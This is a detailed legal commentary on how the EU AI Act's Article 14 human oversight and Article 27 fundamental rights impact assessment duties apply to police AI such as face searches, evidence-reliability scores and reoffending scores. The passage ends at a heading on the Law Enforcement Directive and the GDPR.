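# Human oversight and fundamental rights impact assessment of police AI under Articles 14 and 27 of the EU AI Act

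## Which police AI the Act covers, who is responsible and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses, sets strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses, and places few requirements on most other software. The high-risk list greatly affects police forces because it includes most software that recognises faces from a distance, scores people for risk or assesses whether evidence is genuine. Among these requirements, Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

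After a burglary, an officer might take a still of a face from a camera on a private drive and run it through facial recognition software. The software compares the face with the force's own photographs and lists possible matches, with the likeliest first. The officer might then question or arrest someone on the list. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the software so that the officer, or a colleague assigned to check matches, can understand, question and reject a match. Article 27 requires the force to record, before its first search, whom the searches would affect, how they could be harmed and what the force would do if that happened. Both duties will apply from 2 December 2027, but later for much of the software that police already use.

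### Bans, high-risk systems and the rest

The Act's current wording is easiest to read in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A questionnaire that an officer scores by hand is not an AI system, even if it is used to make predictions.

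The Article 5 bans that matter most to police cover predicting crime from profiling alone, untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build a database, and live facial recognition in public places. The ban on live facial recognition has exceptions for certain victims and missing persons, for imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and for suspects in listed serious crimes. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of product safety law, which rarely concerns police, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list covers eight areas, including biometrics (point 1) and law enforcement (point 6). Articles 14 and 27 apply only to high-risk systems.

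A police force still needs a legal basis outside the high-risk list for the search or the score itself, because points 1 and 6 cover systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. In the burglary, the software company is the provider and is responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. The police force is the deployer and is responsible for the people it assigns to oversee the system and for the impact assessment. A force that writes its own software for its own use is both provider and deployer, since the definition of provider includes public authorities and putting a system into service includes supply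 "for own use".

The term "law enforcement authority" covers more than the police. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify bodies by what they do rather than by name. Under the draft, the term includes prosecutors, probation services, prisons, customs officers when they investigate crimes, and courts in criminal matters. It also includes contractors when an authority delegates work to them. An accounting firm that screens clients to comply with money-laundering law is not covered, because it acts on its own behalf. Administrative offences are also excluded, but whether an offence is administrative depends on its nature and the severity of the penalty as well as its label in national law.

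The Act has a large exclusion for AI that a body uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does not apply if the body also uses the AI for other purposes. The Commission's draft treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for both police and intelligence services. The intelligence service has no deployer duties, but the police force sharing the system does. An intelligence service that also investigates crimes may have to follow the high-risk rules for that work.

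### What the draft guidelines are worth

The entries in Annex III are a few lines each. Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain them, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest version.

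The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final version. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national supervisors to follow the Commission. The sorting of examples is therefore so far the Commission's draft reading of the entries, which are themselves law.

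### Point 1: faces, voices and bodies

The first item of point 1, remote biometric identification, covers police face searches. The European Commission breaks the Act's definition into three conditions: the system is meant to establish who someone is; it does this without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance; and it compares the person's biometric data with a reference database. The face search for the burglar filmed on the drive meets all three. The camera's position on private land makes no difference, because the high-risk entry, unlike the ban on live recognition, is not limited to public places. Searches by voice, gait or tattoo can qualify too. A roadside check that compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's identity card does not qualify, because it only confirms that the driver is who they claim to be.

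The condition about active involvement produces an odd result for custody photographs. When officers routinely photograph an arrested suspect, the suspect counts as actively involved under the draft, despite having little choice about posing, so a database search with that mugshot is not remote. A search for the same man in the same database, perhaps with the same algorithm, falls under the high-risk rules if the picture comes from CCTV but outside this entry if it was taken in custody. One possible justification is that posed photographs give fewer false matches (wrong proposals that two images show the same person), but the Commission does not argue this. Elsewhere the draft lists samples taken "in custody with coercion" as an example of initial identification, a category it discusses under the rules for remote systems. The Commission may mean to distinguish suspects who cooperate from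 those who refuse.

This may matter less in practice than it seems. The Act classifies a product by the purposes its provider states, so software sold for both kinds of search is high-risk.

Analysts may group faces within the footage of a single crime scene to work out what happened. The draft treats this as a step before identification and excludes it, as long as they match nobody against an outside database. But one picture of one suspect can count as a "reference database" when police look for that suspect across recorded footage. The difference is that police are then looking for a particular person. They may also need authorisation from a court or a similar authority to do so. Following a suspect by a red scarf is excluded because it involves no biometric data.

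Point 1 also covers systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from their bodies, such as ethnic origin or health. Software that groups passers-by into age brackets is not high-risk under this item. Emotion recognition systems are covered too, so software that forecasts trouble at a concert from crowd density becomes high-risk if it is also meant to detect anger in faces.

### Point 6: five entries for law enforcement

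Point 6 lists five uses of AI by law enforcement authorities, by others acting on their behalf, or by EU bodies such as Europol that support them. The table gives examples from the European Commission's draft.

| Entry | High-risk | Not high-risk under this entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6(a) Risk of becoming a victim of crime | Domestic violence scores; scores for the likelihood that someone will fall victim to trafficking | Forecasts of dangerous places; warnings of crowd crushes or road accidents |
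| 6(b) Polygraphs and similar tools | Analysis of micro-expressions or pupils during an interrogation; voice stress analysis | Transcription that flags a change of tone without judging truthfulness |
| 6(c) Reliability of evidence | Checks for deepfakes, altered documents and forged signatures; assessment of the credibility of witnesses and informants | Search, translation, transcription and timelines; image enhancement; matching of bullet markings |
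| 6(d) Risk of offending or reoffending | Reoffending scores for detained young suspects, prisoners and candidates for parole | Forecasts of where and when burglaries are likely |
| 6(e) Profiling in detection, investigation or prosecution | Lists of potential suspects built from personal data; flags for extremist affiliation in online posts | Detection of suspicious transactions without an assessment of the person |

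Entry 6(c) applies only during an open investigation or prosecution, and only to software used to assess evidence, not just to handle it. Image enhancement is hard to classify under this test. A sharpened face can mislead an investigator as badly as a wrong finding about a video's authenticity, but the Commission regards sharpening as help for a human expert who will then examine the result.

Point 5(d) is also relevant to police control rooms because it covers systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise the dispatch of first responders, including police.

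### The exemption in Article 6(3), and why profiling rules it out

A system can match an entry in Annex III and still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
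- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

The shared reasoning is that such software does not materially influence a decision. The provider decides this itself, must document its decision, and must register the system in an EU database, where a police force can look it up before buying. Supervisors can overrule the provider and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

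In the draft, the European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. Software that sorts documents into fixed folders performs a procedural task. Ranking the documents, or labelling them as more or less useful, counts as a value judgement, so software that does this loses the exemption. Recommending an outcome in a particular case does not count as a preparatory task. A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a system into modules that look harmless on their own, because components whose joint output shapes a decision about a person count as one system. The draft applies the same rule to AI agents that act in sequence.

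Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as behaviour, reliability or movements. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any evaluation of them. Statistics about a group are not profiling if they involve no personal data, but applying the resulting profile to a named individual is.

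The rule fits the purpose of the exemption, which is meant for software that plays no part in judging a person. A profile is such a judgement. A score under 6(a) or 6(d) almost by definition evaluates someone from personal data, and 6(e) explicitly covers profiling. Very little police software therefore qualifies for the exemption, and what does is clerical, such as programs that check whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk form, gather earlier convictions into a case file, or tag bank records before someone examines their reliability.

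### A human in the process does not change the class

The European Commission classifies such software by its intended purpose, whether or not an officer is involved. Police forces often describe the software as mere support because an officer takes the final decision, but this does not change the purpose of a reoffending score. A provider also cannot cite human oversight as the reason a system is not high-risk, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the draft's example, a system that scores detained young suspects is high-risk even though it decides nothing by itself and the authorities weigh its score alongside other information.

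Human involvement can help a provider only indirectly, as evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory. The draft is not quite consistent on this. In one emergency-services example, it exempts a system for positioning firefighters and flood defences in advance as preparatory, partly because human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the result. A police supplier could try the same argument for a tool that proposes patrol priorities, but the argument would fail for any tool that profiles people.

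### Where regulated risk scores end and the ban begins

Article 5(1)(d) bans the sale and use of AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Point 6(d) covers predictions of the same kind that do not rest solely on profiling, which police may use under conditions. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The European Commission, following a recital of the Act, takes this to mean that there must already be a reasonable suspicion against the person.

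In the draft's examples for 6(d), the facts come from the person's position in the justice system. Reoffending scores for young suspects are lawful in principle because police have already detained them on the basis of verifiable facts. Scores for parole or prison use are also lawful in principle because a court has convicted the person or the person is detained on suspicion.

Reading the exception to cover reoffending scores is generous. It refers to involvement in a criminal activity, which suggests an offence that has already taken place, whereas a reoffending score concerns a possible future offence. A court could accept that a conviction is a verifiable fact and still ask whether the score depends on it or mostly on age, address and family.

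Two examples under 6(e) are even harder to distinguish from the crime prediction that Article 5 bans. One is a system for cases of missing children that filters people on the sex offenders' register by where they live, how they move and what kind of children they abused before. The Commission places it outside the ban where past crimes "and other verifiable facts" support the assessment. But past convictions are facts about earlier crimes, and unless something connects a person with the missing child, the filter differs little from prediction by profile. The other example flags social media users for possible extremist affiliation. The draft explains why this is not social scoring, which Article 5 also bans, but does not consider whether the ban on predicting crime applies, even though it describes the system as one that predicts people's likely future behaviour. That ban may not apply because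 affiliation is not always an offence.

The wording of 6(d) is unclear about criminal records. After the phrase on profiling, the entry continues "or to assess personality traits and characteristics or past criminal behaviour". On a plain reading, software that evaluates past criminal behaviour is high-risk in its own right. The draft guidelines first treat these words as a list of things on which a high-risk system may not solely rely, but then state that any one of the alternatives is enough to make a system high-risk. A tool that scores people from their convictions alone is therefore high-risk on the plain reading, but on the other it falls outside 6(d) and may well be banned, since scoring a person's record is itself a form of profiling. The final guidelines should settle which reading applies.

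### Hard cases

Domestic violence scores are the clearest case of police AI that the Act covers. They use victims' statements, police reports, restraining orders and social services records to estimate how much danger a person faces. They are classified as high-risk even though they are meant to protect people, because the European Commission sees the main danger as a score that is too low, which may lead officers to withhold protection from someone who needs it. Because the scores profile people, no exemption is available, whether police or a criminal court uses them.

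Forecasts of where crime will happen fall outside points 6(a), 6(d) and 6(e), because those entries concern natural persons and a burglary forecast for a district does not evaluate any. The draft applies this even to software that gives whole neighbourhoods a criminality score. Under the Act, the police force therefore owes residents neither an impact assessment nor a system built for oversight, though they may notice the extra patrols. The entries do apply once the software predicts which people in the area will offend.

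The Commission's draft places crime-linkage software just outside point 6(e). This software compares reports of different crimes, including descriptions of suspects, their physical traits and socio-demographic indicators, and suggests that the same offender committed a series of them. The Commission excludes it because it links incidents and makes forecasts without pointing to a particular individual. If a police force then searches a register of named people for matches to the offender description from such a series, it applies a profile to individuals, which falls under point 6(e) by the draft's reasoning.

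Number plate readers are not classified as high-risk because they identify vehicles, even when police are looking for the car of a particular suspect or missing person. The draft acknowledges that the stored data can later reveal a person's travel patterns, but treats this as a risk arising from how police use the data, not as a reason to classify the plate reader as high-risk. Software that used those patterns to evaluate drivers would be a different system with a different purpose.

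Whether software for screening child sexual abuse material is high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that finds such material, or checks whether a seized photograph shows a child, is not high-risk. Neither is software that sorts incoming files into new material, known material and deepfakes, because it sets priorities for investigators and does not judge whether a file is reliable as evidence. A deepfake check on a piece of evidence does judge this, and is a standard example of point 6(c). If the software compares faces or tattoos in the material with a database of suspects, it becomes remote biometric identification under point 1. An investigation unit could easily have all of these functions in one product, which would then be high-risk.

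### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The two institutions signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. For Annex III systems, the classification rules, the technical requirements (including Article 14) and the duties of providers and deployers (including Article 27) now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under product safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

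In the recitals, which set out a law's reasons, the European Parliament and Council attribute the new date to late preparation. The technical standards, common specifications and guidance meant to show providers how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They considered that keeping the old date would have put effective application of the rules at risk and raised costs without justification. One example of the late guidance is the Commission's classification guidelines, which were more than three months overdue even as a draft.

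The delay does not affect every provision. The bans in Article 5, including the one on predicting crime from profiling, have applied since 2 February 2025, except for new ones on sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies already, though in a weaker form since July. Forces must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Police arguably also need an impact assessment already if they want to use live facial recognition in public places, because Article 5(2) allows this only after the force has completed an assessment "as provided for in Article 27". That condition is in the chapter on bans, so on its wording it already applies, even though Article 27 itself does not apply until December 2027.

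The amended Article 111 further delays the Act's application to existing systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only once its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, both must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. AI components of the EU's large databases, such as the Schengen Information System that police use for alerts on people and objects, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

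According to the recitals, the grace period applies to a system's type and model, so it covers more than the phrase "existing systems" suggests. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit in the EU before the cut-off, it may keep selling units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition product in 2029 and lawfully start using it without an Article 27 assessment, provided that someone else in the EU had bought that model before the December 2027 cut-off. The force would then have until August 2030 to comply.

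The date on which a police force's duties begin can depend on whether the system has undergone a significant change in design. Article 111 does not define such a change or use the Act's defined term, "substantial modification". If a supplier puts a new matching algorithm into a product and keeps the old name, the force's duties may begin that day or not until 2030, and neither the Act nor its recitals give a test for deciding which.

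## What Article 14 requires of police systems and the people overseeing them

Article 14 has four paragraphs that apply to every high-risk system and a fifth that adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification. The July 2026 amendments did not change any of them, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the Act, still has the 2024 wording.

Suppose police arrest a man after a fight outside a bar, and his sister sends the investigator a phone video in which the other man strikes first. The force has a tool that scores the reliability of digital evidence, which is a high-risk use under point 6(c). The tool scores the video 22 out of 100. The video is genuine, but the sister's messaging app compressed the file and left traces that resemble editing. If the investigator trusts the score, the suspect may lose the best evidence in his defence. The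 force has assigned one of its forensic video examiners to oversee the tool.

### Oversight by design: Article 14(1) to (3)

Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee while the systems are in use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Neither thorough testing before sale nor a yearly audit of past scores is therefore enough. The examiner needs a screen that shows more than the score of 22, and controls that change what happens to that score. The Act does not define "effectively", so a provider and a supervisor could disagree about whether a particular screen is good enough.

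Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. These include rules on risk management, data quality, transparency and accuracy. A provider who knows that the tool mistakes compression for editing should therefore first train it on compressed files or make it refuse to score them, rather than just telling examiners to be careful with forwarded videos. Examiners should then have to catch only the errors that remain.

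Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An investigator who treats the low score as proof that the sister is lying misuses the tool in a way any supplier could foresee.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The evidence tool has little autonomy if it only scores files. If it also moves low-scoring files out of the main case file without human approval, it has more autonomy, and the oversight measures must be stronger.

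The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, "when technically feasible", or specify one for the deployer, here the police force, to carry out. A built-in measure might withhold the score until the examiner has entered an independent assessment. The force, for its part, could be required to have a second examiner look at any video a suspect offers in defence. Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of measure, but a provider would struggle to justify leaving everything to the force, because Article 14(1) makes oversight part of the system's design.

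A non-binding guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, treats autonomy as a choice between two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can reverse the result later. AESIA generally recommends having a human in the loop for high-risk systems, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. The examiner would then confirm or correct the 22 before the investigator saw it. The guide leaves the choice to the deployer, which gives the deployer too much freedom where the provider has already made that choice. If the instructions for use require every score to be checked before it is used, a police force may not switch to checking afterwards.

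### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The qualifier lets providers leave some features out of simple tools, but it gives them less leeway when a tool's score can decide whether a court ever sees a piece of evidence.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. The examiner should know that the tool handles compressed files badly and be able to see that this file came through a messaging app. The examiner also needs an overview of results across cases, to be able to notice if, for example, a phone maker changes its camera software and the share of low scores doubles within a month.

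A tool would fail this test if it came with only one accuracy figure from laboratory tests and no record of past scores, or if its safety depended on the software detecting its own limits. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, lists two flawed assumptions that apply here: that automated systems will operate only within predetermined conditions, and that they will hand control to humans in atypical situations. The tool in the example did neither, since it scored a kind of file it could not assess reliably and gave no warning.

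Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It is the weakest of the five points because it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, and an examiner can be aware of it and still give in to it. The measures must also serve the aim in Article 14(2) of minimising risk. A warning at login might satisfy point (b) read literally, but it does little to reduce risk if examiners click it away each morning.

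AESIA suggests a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. A trainer could give examiners genuine videos with falsely low scores and count how often they accept the scores. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a planted error in live work could cause a real one. That limit makes sense for police, because a planted score could end up in a case file. A tool would arguably fail point (b) if its display pushed examiners towards agreement, for example with a red "manipulated" banner and a preselected "confirm" button.

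Correctly interpreting the output, under point (c), is harder than it seems when the output is a score. The chance that a video is fake depends partly on how many of the videos that reach the force are fake, so it is a mistake to read a score of 22 out of 100 as a 78 per cent chance that the video is fake. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 videos are fake, and that the tool gives low scores to 90 per cent of the fakes but also to 10 per cent of the genuine videos. It then gives low scores to 45 fakes and 95 genuine videos, so about two-thirds of the videos with low scores are genuine.

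A provider could meet point (c) by explaining what the score measures, giving error rates for this type of file and marking the features that lowered the score. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which show the user what would have changed the output. An examiner who learned that the same video would score 81 without the compression traces would know to check those traces. A score with no explanation of its scale would not meet point (c), however accurate the tool was on average.

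Point (d) requires that overseers be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but on a natural reading the examiner disregards the score by leaving it out of the assessment and overrides it by entering a different finding in its place. Reversing the score would mean undoing its effects, such as restoring a video that the software has moved to a folder of discarded material or retracting a score it has sent to the prosecutor.

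A comment box would not satisfy point (d) if the 22 stayed at the top of the report whatever the examiner wrote. A harder case is software that lets the examiner accept a score with one click but requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reject it. The examiner can still override the score, but agreeing is much easier. Asking for reasons in both cases would keep the record without favouring either choice.

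The last ability, under point (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". This requirement suits moving machinery better than a tool that scores files, but it is still useful here. If the examiner notices the compression fault halfway through a batch of 400 videos, stopping the tool should leave the remaining files clearly marked as unscored. The state is not safe if those files show an empty field that investigators read as "nothing suspicious". A tool that only the supplier could switch off would more clearly fail the requirement. AESIA adds that the organisation needs a continuity plan, which for the force would mean being able to examine videos by hand while the tool is stopped.

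### What the provider must tell the force

Several of these abilities depend on information that only the provider has. Article 13 therefore requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, including the intended purpose, the accuracy that the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The effect of compression should be listed among these circumstances. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

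The provider must describe, "where applicable", the tool's ability to explain its output and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A provider whose tool gives no reasons for its scores has a weak argument that the first requirement does not apply, because Article 13(1) separately requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

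### What the force must do: Articles 26 and 4

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which the July amendments also left unchanged. Under Article 26(2), the people whom the force assigns to oversee the tool must have the competence, training, authority and support that the task requires. The Act doesn't define these terms. In the example, competence would include knowing how video compression works, and training would cover the tool's known errors. Authority means that the examiner can reject the score even if a senior investigator wants to close the case. Support mostly means enough time, but the examiner may also need the sister's phone, which might still hold the original file.

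The force must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the instructions call for original files, officers should ask for the phone that holds them before scoring a forwarded copy. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves the force free to organise its own resources and activities in carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

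The overseer must be able to monitor the tool, and the force has its own duty to monitor it. If the force has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The force must report any serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.

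Police must still report problems, but they may withhold sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The force would have to report that the tool underrates compressed videos, but could withhold the videos if disclosing them might damage a case. The provider might then struggle to reproduce the fault.

Article 26(6) requires the force to keep the system's automatically generated logs, to the extent that it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Criminal cases often last longer than six months, so a force that deletes logs at that point may be unable to show a court how the tool reached its score. The duty covers only what the system records. AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, but Article 26(6) does not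 require it. If the supplier provides no field for the examiner's finding, the log will contain the 22 but no record of who checked it.

A police force can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A detective unit that used an ordinary chatbot to judge the credibility of witness statements could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet all the requirements of Article 14. The chatbot's maker would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

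The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies more widely, to all staff and others who operate or use AI on the force's behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Until July 2026, deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The weaker duty that replaced this does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

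Overseers will still need the "necessary" competence and training under Article 26(2), because the sentence about guarantees refers only to the duty in Article 4. The softer wording does matter for an investigator who reads the score without being the assigned overseer, and who is therefore covered by Article 4 but not Article 26(2). It also matters for older tools, because Article 4 already applies to them, while the grace period may postpone Article 26.

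### The Delft critique

Article 14 describes in detail what overseers must be able to do but puts little emphasis on their responsibilities. Constantino (2022) made this objection in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, written while the Act was still a proposal. The paper tests Article 14 against the conditions of "street-level bureaucracies", public services such as police departments whose front-line staff have considerable discretion in applying general rules to individual people. Constantino argues that the lack of emphasis on responsibilities may keep the Article from succeeding in such organisations, and that fundamental rights could suffer as a result.

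The argument is theoretical, but it applies easily to the example. Even if the tool has an excellent interface, a clear explanation and a working override, an examiner with forty videos to clear by Friday can accept all forty scores. Article 14 does not forbid this.

Article 26(2) obliges the force to assign oversight to a capable person and give that person authority and support. If examiners have no time to do their checks, they lack the necessary support and the force is in breach. It makes sense to put this duty on the force because it decides on staffing and deadlines. A personal duty would let the force blame examiners for conditions they did not create.

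Articles 13 and 26(1) together can give an overseer quite specific tasks, but the provider writes them. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the police force must ensure that its staff follow those instructions. For example, if the instructions require the examiner to inspect the original file before confirming a low score, the force has to make sure this happens. Providers have a commercial reason to keep the tasks light, since a force that compares products will notice how much staff time each video takes.

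The Act also doesn't specify how skilled or rested an overseer must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists drawn directly from Article 14 and warns that they may fall short of the Act's broader goal of reducing risk. Such a list could be extended indefinitely, for example to cover the specific skills an overseer needs or the longest permissible stretch of oversight work. It is also unclear how often to re-evaluate the oversight process.

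In police work, the overseer assigned under Article 26(2) is seldom the only person making decisions, a difficulty the Article does not solve. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* uses the plural "humans" because so many human decisions go into the process. It is based on interviews in German law enforcement, including with experts who document and evaluate images and videos. In the example, an examiner may check the score, an investigator may read a one-line summary of it, and a prosecutor may see only a note in the file that the video is unreliable. The Act requires the examiner to be competent to question the score. It requires much less of the investigator and the prosecutor, even though their decisions affect the suspect more directly.

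The critique is therefore right on a narrower point. Outside remote biometric identification, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to examine a particular output before the police act on it. If the force had assigned a competent examiner with enough time, and the instructions did not call for a check of every score, it could have complied with Article 26 even though nobody looked at the sister's video before the investigator set it aside. The provider might be in breach for specifying such weak measures, but any protection for the suspect in that case would have to come from other law.

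### The unfinished standard and guidelines

A technical standard could narrow this gap by specifying which oversight measures suppliers should build and describe. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

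In February 2026, the German technical association VDE still expected the rules on oversight to appear in EN 18229-1, along with those on logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published the draft (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

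The draft's table of contents, released by DIN, goes further than the Act in several places. It includes testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, although the whole part on automation bias fills less than a page. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own entry. The draft also covers overload, sets conditions for measures that providers leave to deployers, and limits the residual risk in such cases. Depending on its terms, that limit could stop a provider from leaving the compression problem to the examiners.

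The standard will help police forces less than suppliers. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for the same draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and not specific to any sector. The presumption of conformity also applies only to the system, so a force could not use it to show that its examiners have the competence and support that Article 26(2) requires.

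Comments on the draft may come too late for the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the overdue standards. If the public enquiry has a positive outcome, they skip the final formal vote and deal with the comments only in the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, a police examiner who reported a practical flaw in September 2026 would have to wait until the second edition for a fix.

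Official guidance is further behind. The European Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to publish guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and on the obligations of providers and deployers, including Article 26. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a draft of either, though it has sought feedback on a draft template for the Article 27 impact assessment. The most detailed official guidance on Article 14 so far may be AESIA's guide, which uses a welfare payment system and an insulin pump as its worked examples.

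## Human review in police data protection law and court rulings

Since 2018, data protection law has required police forces to involve people in some automated decisions, and judges have begun to rule on what those people must do. Their rulings also matter for Article 14, because courts will have to interpret it with little official guidance.

### Deciding, monitoring and reviewing

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. Suppose a police force uses software to score how likely arrested suspects are to reoffend and to recommend whether the prosecutor should seek detention. A custody sergeant might have to approve each recommendation before it leaves the station. Or the recommendations might go out automatically while an inspector monitors them and can hold any of them back. Or an analyst might check last month's recommendations in bulk.

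*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human involvement by asking what would happen without the person. If the process could not produce a decision, the involvement is constitutive, as with the sergeant. If the process would run anyway but the person can stop or change the result, it is corrective, as with the inspector. The analyst's involvement is also corrective, but it can only improve future recommendations, which doesn't help a suspect who was detained last month. If the force held every recommendation until the analyst had checked the batch, the analyst would be doing the same job as the inspector, but with a delay.

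Baum and Laux add a fourth arrangement, in which someone limits in advance what the system may do and revises those limits based on experience. For example, a chief officer might forbid the software to recommend detention for anyone under 18.

A person can take part in every decision without overseeing the system. Suppose a sergeant must approve each of the software's recommendations, has sixty cases to clear in a shift, and sees only a name, a score and an "approve" button. The software has been counting dropped charges as convictions, but the sergeant can't see the record behind the score, and so would approve a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An inspector with the case files, enough time and some knowledge of the software's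 faults could meet that definition without reviewing most of the recommendations.

They conclude that a good corrective arrangement may protect people better than formal approval of each decision. This doesn't necessarily contradict AESIA's preference for approval of each action. Approval guarantees someone a chance to prevent harm, but doesn't give them the means to recognise it.

Baum and Laux's taxonomy fits Article 14 imperfectly. They define oversight as corrective, whereas Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a face match before police may act on it. If the process ends with the software's proposed match, these two people are outside it and correct its result, but if it ends with an arrest, they are part of it. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on how one delimits the process, and they do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms.

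The sergeant will often be the only plausible overseer. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to act to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having an independent person review patterns across cases, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A sergeant who reads the file before seeing the score probably could, but one who has used the tool for years may have come to see suspects in its terms, even when rejecting its advice.

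### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and Article 22 of the GDPR

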